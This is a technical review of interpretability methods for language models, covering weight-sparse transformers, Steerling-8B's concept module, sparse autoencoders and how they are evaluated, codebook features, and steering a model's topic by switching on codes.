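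Korznikov and colleagues argue that layers can be made wider without a proportional increase in computation. They point to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers are 8 to 64 times wider because they contain many alternative MLP blocks but use only a few for each token. It is unknown whether the formula would hold for such models, since all 35 models in the study had five layers and were trained only on children's stories.

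### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places in the residual stream. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

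Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed raised the loss but made the parts responsible for a given task smaller and easier to trace. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights had a lower loss, and its parts were smaller and easier to trace. In principle, a developer could therefore regain the lost performance by making the network larger.

The researchers estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. The main obstacle is the hardware. At this level of sparsity, only about 4,200 of the 4.2 million weights in a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix are non-zero, but graphics processors get most of their speed from special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest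 of the chip, which can skip the zeros, performs about 60 trillion. Skipping them could therefore be faster only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero, and in the researchers' tests it was faster only below 1%.

Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this type can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specialised chips, because routing each weight individually takes up chip space that could otherwise be used for arithmetic. Training is also less efficient because the optimizer still stores and updates information about weights that are currently zero. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

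OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes developing more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In early experiments on the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. The dense model can stay in use at its normal speed and quality while people study the sparse one. But training the sparse model still takes compute, and explanations drawn from it apply to the dense model only as far as the bridges are accurate.

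### Steerling-8B and its concept module

The largest of these models with built-in units is Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, the company that developed it, so they are reporting on their own product. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept module comes after the last transformer layer and splits that layer's activation h into three parts:

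h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. The third, ε, is the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

The score for each possible output token is a linear function of h, so it splits into the same three parts. Suppose h = (2, 1), with k̂ = (1.5, 0), û = (0.3, 0.8) and ε = (0.2, 0.2). If the vector for some output token is (1, 1), its score is 3, with 1.5 from named concepts, 1.1 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder.

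One training loss compares the activity of the named concepts with labels that another model assigned to each passage. Two others train the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out and discourage the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops ε so that the model learns not to depend on it.

Because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to h when the model is in use. The module therefore removes no information, much like an SAE with its error added back, and any loss in performance must come from how it changes training. Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving ε out, which made the module a true bottleneck, but the model's ability dropped enough that they kept ε. In the finished base model, ε accounts for about 12% of the contributions to the output scores.

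Madsen and colleagues describe the cost of interpretability as a "small, fixed" offset that does not grow with scale. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the concept module, at four levels of computation. For each type, they fitted the lowest loss at each level to a power law in the amount of computation C:

L = a × C^α

Adding concepts changed the scaling exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. At these rates, ten times as much computation would lower the loss of the ordinary next-token model by 13% and that of the concept version by 15%. The concept version would eventually have the lower loss if this trend continued, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to a handicap in the smallest models. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million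 but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because its size depends largely on the number of concepts.

These results are good evidence that the performance gap did not grow over the tested range. They don't show that the gap is constant, since a difference in slope means it changes with scale. A second fit, which estimates the loss remaining with unlimited data and parameters, gave 1.86 for ordinary next-token models and 1.19 for those with concepts. It is hard to see why a concept module would make text so much more predictable, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Extrapolations far beyond the tested range are therefore unreliable.

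Steerling-8B itself can only be compared with other developers' models, which Madsen and colleagues say were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives each model's average scores before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
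| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 6 points, or 11%, below the average of the others, which fits the company's description of "within ~10%". After instruction tuning, the gap is about 12 points, or 26%.

It is unclear how much of either gap comes from the concept module. The other models had more computation, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's weak results to decisions unrelated to concepts, such as hiding too many tokens late in pretraining, which lowered its scores on knowledge tests, and including little mathematics and code. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the concept module would separate these causes.

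Labelling the training data with concepts takes additional computation. Guide Labs did this by running a 600-million-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this took about 2% as much computation as training Steerling-8B, not counting the work of building the concept library.

### Running a model on an SAE's reconstruction

A sparse dictionary fitted after training does not affect a model's predictions as long as researchers add the reconstruction error back. Running the model on the reconstruction alone lowers its performance, and is the fairer comparison with a codebook. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features to GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the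 activations at that point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of its pretraining compute.

By another common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

The "loss recovered" score compares an SAE's reconstruction with setting the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, an SAE that scores 98.2% still raises the loss by 0.18, which a developer might need much more training to make up. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of lost performance unless it is reported with the loss itself.

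The 10% estimate for GPT-4 is not directly comparable with the results for codebooks. Pythia models of different sizes train on the same text, so the 160-million-parameter model that performs like the codebook version took roughly a third of the larger model's pretraining compute. Additional compute reduces the loss more slowly as models grow, so the same rise in loss corresponds to a larger share of compute in GPT-4 than in a small model. The difference between a third and 10% therefore doesn't show that codebooks reduce performance less than the SAE does. The two methods also differ in scope, since the codebooks replace the output of every attention head and the SAE acts at a single layer.

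A wider SAE would help only up to a point. The researchers fitted a formula for the share of the activations' variance that an SAE misses, given its number of features and k. One term in it does not depend on the number of features:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The formula's lower limit on error is 0.20 for k = 32 active features and 0.18 for k = 128. If the formula holds, an SAE for GPT-4 with k = 32 would miss about a fifth of the variance however many features it had to choose from. The researchers suggest that some of this variance may be unstructured noise, in which case missing it might do little harm. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

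### Adapting the model or the dictionary

Researchers can also fit an SAE to a trained model and then briefly fine-tune the model around it, which is a middle option between keeping the model frozen and training it with its units from the start. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with low-rank adapters, which learn a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices, instead of adjusting every weight separately. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, an adapter of rank 64 has 256,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4 million.

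The method inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model and trains adapters only in the layers after it, so the SAE's features remain active on the same tokens. After 15 million tokens of training, this closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original. The adapters were still improving when training stopped, and higher ranks helped further. Much of the increase in loss from using a reconstruction therefore comes from later layers that are not adapted to it, as Tamkin and colleagues' experiments with frozen models also suggest. The drawback, which they also conceded for codebooks, is that people would be interpreting a modified model, though one modified much less than a codebook model.

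Researchers can also adapt the SAE instead of the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes a trained SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, as McDougall and colleagues did with some of their dictionaries. Fine-tuning the whole SAE worked best, but a rank-2 adapter achieved more than half of the improvement. Such a small correction can't reorganize thousands of features, so much of the original error must have had a simple cause.

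Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, set a limit on next-token loss in advance and look for the strictest constraint that stays within it. They add an on-or-off gate to every connection between two tokens in every attention head of a pretrained model, then fine-tune it. The model learns the probability that each gate is open, and training minimizes the expected number of open gates while requiring the loss to stay below the limit. Training puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the limit and more on closing gates when it is below.

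The target for GPT-2 was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. For OLMo-7B, it was 2.29, compared with 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% of connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. In a 64-token text, the average GPT-2 head therefore has fewer than ten open connections.

This loss in performance is far smaller than the one codebooks caused on WikiText, but the constraint is also different. It limits only which tokens can exchange information. An open connection still carries an ordinary activation, and the MLP blocks keep their polysemantic neurons.

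## Testing whether a unit stands for one thing

The lost performance is worth accepting only if the units are easier to understand than ordinary neurons. The quickest of several tests for this is to read some of the texts that activate a unit, and the most demanding is to check whether a method can recover units that researchers already know.

### Reading the texts that activate a unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used this test on models they had designed to have clearer neurons. They replaced the usual function in each MLP block with one they call SoLU, which multiplies each entry of a list by its softmax probability:

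SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large entries suppress small ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses a single neuron therefore keeps its strength, while one spread over many neurons loses most of it.

Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent a minute or two reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

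SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer norm after it restored the lost performance, but layer norm rescales all the activations together, so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk can become large again. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After layer norm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the model was passing on other features through weak activations, which people miss if they read only the top examples. Elhage and colleagues later noted that they had become more pessimistic about the test because it shows only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active.

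A code is either on or off, so a reader can sample from all the tokens where it is active. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months that follow a preposition, names beginning with B, and units of area. But the active token isn't always the relevant one. A code for fighting in their TinyStories model could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information in nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. The reader then has to look at the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find a theme by chance. Some codes in the state-machine model had no discernible pattern.

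### Checking activations against a rule

A stricter test compares a unit with an explicit rule. Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the unit is active. Suppose the rule is that a token is the second digit of state 40, and 200 tokens in the data fit it. A code that is active on 100 tokens, 97 of which fit the rule, has a precision of 97% and a recall of 48.5%.

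In the state machine, Tamkin and colleagues used each state code to detect its state. They compared it with the most precise neuron for that state, whose threshold they set to match the code's recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%. A unit that was active at random would score about 0.5%, since the second digit of any one state makes up about one token in 200. The best neurons therefore did much better than chance, although the researchers had seen no consistent pattern in the tokens that activated neurons most. The averages cover only codes already identified as state codes and leave out those without a clear pattern.

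For the language models, the researchers had to write their own rules, so they picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a text-matching pattern for each. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. But this comparison favours the codes, because the researchers chose the patterns to fit codes that already looked interpretable, and nobody ran the reverse test of writing patterns for the clearest neurons and then searching for the best code.

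Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that they reduced it by searching every neuron in the network. They put the number at 410 million, but that is the model's parameter count. A model of this shape has about 100,000 MLP neurons, and its attention codebooks have 3.84 million codes, so there were still many more codes than neurons. The patterns are also imperfect. The one for countries leaves out some countries and spellings, which makes both codes and neurons look less precise than they are.

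Precision does not measure how much of a property a code covers. A code could be active on only a tenth of the years beginning with 2 and still have perfect precision, so anyone using it to find those years would miss most of them.

The comparison with neurons is also a weak test, since researchers developed SAEs because neurons make poor units. No study seems to have tested built-in codes and SAE features on the same text with the same rules. The closest is by Quirke and colleagues, who compared binary and graded transcoders, both fitted after training. Besides the interpretability scores described earlier, they tested how well a simple classifier could recognise labelled concepts from a few units. The binary version scored higher at three of the four layers they tested, for example 66.9 to 60.3 at layer 9, but lower at the first layer, 64.5 to 69.4.

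### Codes that merge several states

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active for only one state, or for only one combination of a state and the next digit. Nearly all codes were pure early in the network, but purity fell in the later layers because of the merged states mentioned earlier.

Whether a code is polysemantic can depend on whether we describe it by its inputs or by what comes next. In a sequence of two-digit states, suppose the only successor of state 18 that begins with 4 is 42, and the only successor of state 07 that begins with 9 is 92. The next digit after 1, 8, 4 or after 0, 7, 9 must then be 2. A code that is active in both cases looks polysemantic if we list its inputs, but "the next digit is 2" describes it exactly.

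Such cases must be common in this dataset. The machine has 1,000 possible moves and 686 combinations of a state and a next digit, so at least 372 of the combinations have only one possible successor. Each of these determines the digit that follows. Since there are only ten digits, a layer that prepares the prediction could represent more than half of the combinations with ten codes. Consistent with this, the last MLP block used 247 codes, compared with 1,027 two layers earlier.

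*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) requires that people can interpret both when a unit is active and what it does to later layers, and that the two interpretations agree. A code for "the next digit is 2" meets this standard. But the states that shared a code had similar but not always identical predictions. Where the predictions differ, the shared code loses information, which may be one reason this model makes so many moves that the machine doesn't allow.

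The same question arises in ordinary language models, where later layers also have to turn what the model has computed into a prediction. A person who labels a code in a later layer only from the texts that activate it may see unrelated contexts, even though the code has one consistent effect.

### Codes in image generators

Many image generators first produce a grid of codes, which a decoder then turns into a picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, looked for the codes that represent a given concept, such as a type of animal. Counting the most frequent codes doesn't work well, because many of them depict the background. Their method, CORTEX, instead does the following:

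1. It generates images of each concept and trains a classifier to identify the concept from the grid of codes.
2. For each position in a grid, it estimates how much a small change in the code's vector would affect the classifier's answer.
3. It selects the most influential codes in each image, and then the ones it has selected most often across many images.

Yang and colleagues selected a set of codes for each concept, rather than a single code. To test these sets, they masked the corresponding parts of the images and measured how much this lowered the confidence of four other image classifiers. The selected codes lowered confidence more than the baselines, which included codes picked at random.

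They also used the method to look for bias. When the prompt asked for a doctor without mentioning race, the images had an average of 8.55 codes associated with white doctors and 2.32 associated with black doctors.

The CORTEX results suggest that concepts in an image generator correspond to combinations of codes, and critics of Tamkin and colleagues might worry that the same is true of language models. But CORTEX looks for combinations from the start, so it doesn't test whether individual codes have clear meanings. Its explanations also depend on a classifier, and the best classifier picked the right concept out of 1,000 only 53% of the time. A code in an image generator has to reproduce the colours and textures of a small patch, so there is little reason to expect it to represent a whole object. An activation in a language model, by contrast, may already combine information from the whole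 text.

### Automated descriptions

People can't read examples for millions of units, so researchers often rely on the automated description test. On this test, neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer scored 0.866, against 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The 95% confidence intervals, from 100 random neurons per model, were 0.82–0.91 and 0.55–0.65. Korznikov and colleagues also looked at 20 random neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, and the moral at the end of a story.

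This is the best evidence that units can be both built-in and easy to interpret without being discrete. However, half of the 20 test texts activated the neuron, and the researchers sampled these in proportion to activation strength. A neuron with unrelated weak activations could therefore still score well. Quirke and colleagues instead sampled evenly across the range of strengths, which makes the test harder for graded units.

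The score also does not directly measure whether a unit has one meaning. If a neuron responds equally often to city names and to dates, the description "city names or dates" could score 1.0. The description "city names" would be right on half the active texts and all the inactive ones, for a score of 0.75. The inactive texts are usually random, which makes them easy to rule out. A feature that responds only to the word "Arsenal" could get a perfect score with the description "football" if none of the inactive texts were about football.

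Sparse autoencoders did well on this kind of test from the beginning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports higher scores for SAE features than for individual entries of the activation, random directions, and directions found by principal or independent component analysis. But high scores can be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested Pythia models of many sizes and found that SAEs often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. This can happen because even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so a feature that responds only to the word "the" can be easy to describe without showing anything about what the network has learned.

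Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder vectors, so the SAE could learn only thresholds and decoder directions. A third let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. They compared all three with fully trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

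| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Passing any of these tests is therefore not proof that an SAE has found the features a model uses. The results don't show that full training achieves nothing, though, because the partly random SAEs also learned from data. Even with a fixed decoder, the encoder learns when each feature should be active, and the description test depends only on that. The third version also lets directions move a long way. A vector that starts at right angles to a useful direction can turn about 37 degrees toward it, raising their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6.

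A unit with a clear description isn't necessarily important to the model. Quirke and colleagues sorted features into groups by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect.

### Recovering known units

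The descriptions would be easier to judge against a known right answer, which the sparse transformer provides. The output of each of its MLP blocks is a sum of vectors from eight active neurons, and the vector each neuron adds is known exactly. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE and a transcoder to one of these blocks. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at once, matching the block's neurons.

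For each of the N neurons, they found the learned direction most similar to the neuron's vector v, and then averaged the similarities:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ)

Here r is a learned direction. If the neurons' vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the best matches are 0.8 and 1, so the score is 0.9. The researchers repeated the comparison with other values of k and with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens instead of the k largest for each token.

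| Setting | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| k = 8 | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 |

The SAE could have represented the correct answer exactly by using the neurons' own vectors as its decoder directions. Instead it learned other directions that rebuilt the output with an error of only about 4%, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that a dictionary has found the right parts. The transcoder's error was about 1%, even though predicting the output from the input seems harder than reconstructing it. The input determines which neurons are active, and directions that merely rebuild the output would not be enough to predict it.

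In a 256-dimensional space, 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.23, and the SAE did better than that. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so even the transcoder's best matches were often far from the true vectors. An average also doesn't show how many neurons a method recovered nearly perfectly.

The experiment's design favors the transcoder, which has almost the same form as the block it imitates. The transcoder still did better when changing k or using BatchTopK removed the exact match, but the transcoder and the block both still had a sparse layer between two matrices. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model. The neurons are certainly the parts the block adds together, but the claim that each has one meaning rests on the description scores. In an ordinary model, whose neurons are polysemantic, there may be no equally definite list of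 parts to recover.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match with a cosine above 0.8.

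In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about 6 of every 100 activations and the rarest in about 3 of every million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE now recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones. Missing a rare direction adds very little to the average error, so training only weakly favours learning a feature for it. This is a concern for anyone who uses SAEs to look for rare but important behaviour.

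The state machine was the equivalent test for codes, but it was easier because its states are all fairly common and each codebook has 10,000 codes for fewer than 800 states and combinations. It can't show how well codes would represent many rare properties.

### Why training may favour mixed units

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that the next-token loss itself can favour polysemantic neurons.

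Their example has four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. Each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can distinguish only two situations. The last column of the table gives the average squared error if the model instead had to reconstruct the features as four unit vectors at right angles to each other. This column is not part of their example.

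| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Next-token loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower next-token loss, so training would tend to produce it. The squared error is the same whether the neuron has one meaning or two. Bricken and colleagues make this point in general terms to explain why they expect SAEs, which learn to minimise squared error, to have less of this problem. But a loss that is the same for clear and mixed units doesn't rule out mixed ones.

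The on-or-off neuron in this example is equivalent to a codebook with two codes and k = 1. With four features, at least one code has to cover more than one feature. With four or more codes, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Codes therefore mix features here because there are fewer codes than features. That may be why codes worked so well in the state machine, where there were many more codes than states.

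The frequency of the features also matters. If A occurred 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the neuron that is on only for A would have the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.44. In ordinary language, a few properties are common and most are rare, so the common ones might get clean codes while the rare ones share codes. The codes that researchers notice first would then be clearer than the typical code.

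On-or-off codes prevent the problem that Elhage and colleagues found with SoLU. An inactive code contributes exactly zero, so no later step can amplify it, and an active code has no strength that could carry extra information. The network may still encode extra information in other ways, as the very frequent features in Quirke and colleagues' binary transcoders suggest. The sparse transformer falls between SoLU and on-or-off codes because its active neurons keep their strengths.

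The sparse transformer's high score of 0.866 doesn't contradict Bricken and colleagues, who concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. The result fits their example if 8,192 neurons per layer are enough for most of the properties that matter in simple children's stories. A model trained on the whole range of text would have to represent far more properties, and it might need impractically wide layers to keep them separate.

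### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

When researchers fit a wider post-hoc dictionary, a feature from a narrower one often splits into several more specific features. Elhage and colleagues saw the same splitting in neurons. A small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers corresponded to separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger model. Each specific feature may be clear, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so there may be no single correct list. Someone who wants to switch off the general property also has to find all the specific features.

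Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one direction, a, represents words that begin with S, and another, b, represents snakes. Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the activation for "snake" is a + b. An SAE could represent it with both features, at a total strength of 2, or learn a single feature for "snake" in the direction of a + b, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature is sparser, so training pushes the SAE toward it. The feature for words beginning with S then doesn't activate on "snake". Its precision is still perfect and its top examples look right, so only a test of recall would reveal the exception.

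Codes have no obvious protection against this. With k = 1, a codebook can represent a combination of properties only by giving it its own code, as in the earlier example of the complaint about football. With a larger k, using one code for a common combination frees another code to describe something else.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted SAEs that differed only in this seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, fitted to an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than older ReLU SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list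 of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in almost all of the other SAEs or in almost none, and the second group was smaller. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because they used a much larger dictionary on a larger model.

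The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words much more often (39% against 11%), while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still raised the language model's loss much less.

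The unstable features still occupied similar regions of activation space in different SAEs, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has a feature in the direction (1, 1, 1). That feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the first three, so it would not count as a match, although both SAEs describe the same region. Asking what one feature means may be the wrong question in such a region, because another SAE would have different features there.

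Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from several SAEs, selected those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize new SAEs. The new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, so a dictionary can be more repeatable with little loss of accuracy.

Two SAEs fitted to the same model with different seeds give competing descriptions of a single computation. When codebooks are built in, training with two seeds produces two different models, each computing with its own codes, so both sets of codes could be correct. It would still be useful to know whether the same codes reappear, because labels from one model might then help to interpret another. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of the sparse transformers with the same seed, so those models can't be used to test whether the same neurons reappear across seeds.

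## Steering with units built in during training

A clear description of a unit doesn't show that the unit affects the model's output, so Tamkin and colleagues also steered their models. Steering means changing a model's output by changing its activations while it runs. With codebooks, this only requires replacing some of the selected codes with others.

### Moving the model to another state

The state-machine model selects one code per codebook for each token, so replacing that code replaces the codebook's entire output. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes that the MLP blocks had selected for one state with the codes for another, then ran the rest of the model. If the codes represent states, the model should then predict the digits that follow the new state.

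To compare the predictions, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they have no outcomes in common. The researchers rescaled it so that its value without any intervention was 1.

For example, suppose the digits 1 and 2 are equally likely after the old state, and 2 and 3 are equally likely after the new one.

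| Predicted probability of 1, 2 and 3 | Divergence from the new state | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% (old state) | 0.347 | 1 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.108 | 0.31 |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% (new state) | 0 | 0 |

Moving half of the misplaced probability to the correct digit lowers the divergence by more than two thirds. The divergence can therefore be low even when a noticeable amount of probability is still on the wrong digit.

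Across 500 random state changes, replacing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state. Replacing the codes for a state and the following digit made the prediction nearly identical to the one for the new state. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the model stores the state mainly across several MLP layers. If only one layer is changed, the others still add codes for the old state to the residual stream, so controlling the state requires finding its code in each of these layers.

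With one code per codebook, the swap replaces the whole output of several MLP blocks, which makes the size of the effect less surprising. An ordinary network would probably also change its prediction if somebody copied in the outputs its MLP blocks produce for another state. Codebooks add a single stored vector per layer that can stand for a state wherever it occurs, and that people can find by reading examples. The test covers only the next digit, and the model often breaks the machine's rules when it generates longer sequences.

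### Steering the topic of a text

For ordinary language, Tamkin and colleagues used the models with codebooks on their attention heads and eight active codes per head. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, because a topic usually lasts for a whole passage.
2. They read other texts that activated these codes and kept the codes that were often active on the same topic.
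3. They gave the model a prompt and switched the codes on at every token, both in the prompt and in the text the model wrote.
4. They counted how many of the resulting texts mentioned the topic.

They switched on topic codes in two ways. In the milder version, a topic code replaced the selected code least similar to the head's activation, and the other seven stayed. If a head had several codes for the topic, each replaced one selected code. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight selected codes. The table gives the share of texts that mentioned the topic in the WikiText model.

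| Topic | Topic codes | Heads containing them | Unsteered | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The model has 384 attention heads, so even steering toward songs changed fewer than 3% of them. The milder version was milder for some topics than for others. The 18 video-game codes were in only four heads, so on average they replaced more than half of the selected codes in those heads. The song codes replaced only one or two selected codes per head. This may be one reason the milder version worked best for video games and worst for songs.

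In the TinyStories model, the researchers used only the milder version.

| Topic | Topic codes | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 8 | 2.5% | 65.0% |
| Slide | 12 | 2.5% | 95.0% |
| Friend | 9 | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Flower | 8 | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Fire | 16 | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Baby | 15 | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Princess | 14 | 40.0% | 87.5% |

Although the codes were on at every token, the topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted the context. In one example, the WikiText model continued "The war was fought" with an account of 1914. With the video-game codes on, it went on to describe a game's release and reviews. This suggests that the codes influence the subject of the text, not just the likelihood of one particular word at every step.

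### How far the topic counts can be trusted

The researchers counted a text as mentioning a topic if it contained a word from a short list. For video games, the only word was "game", so an article about a football match could count. The list for princesses included "king" and "castle". If the search also matched parts of words, "king" would match "looking", which might help explain why 40% of the unsteered stories counted as mentioning princesses.

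All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the milder version raised the number of texts about films from 11 to 17 and about songs from 8 to 13. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the larger effects could not.

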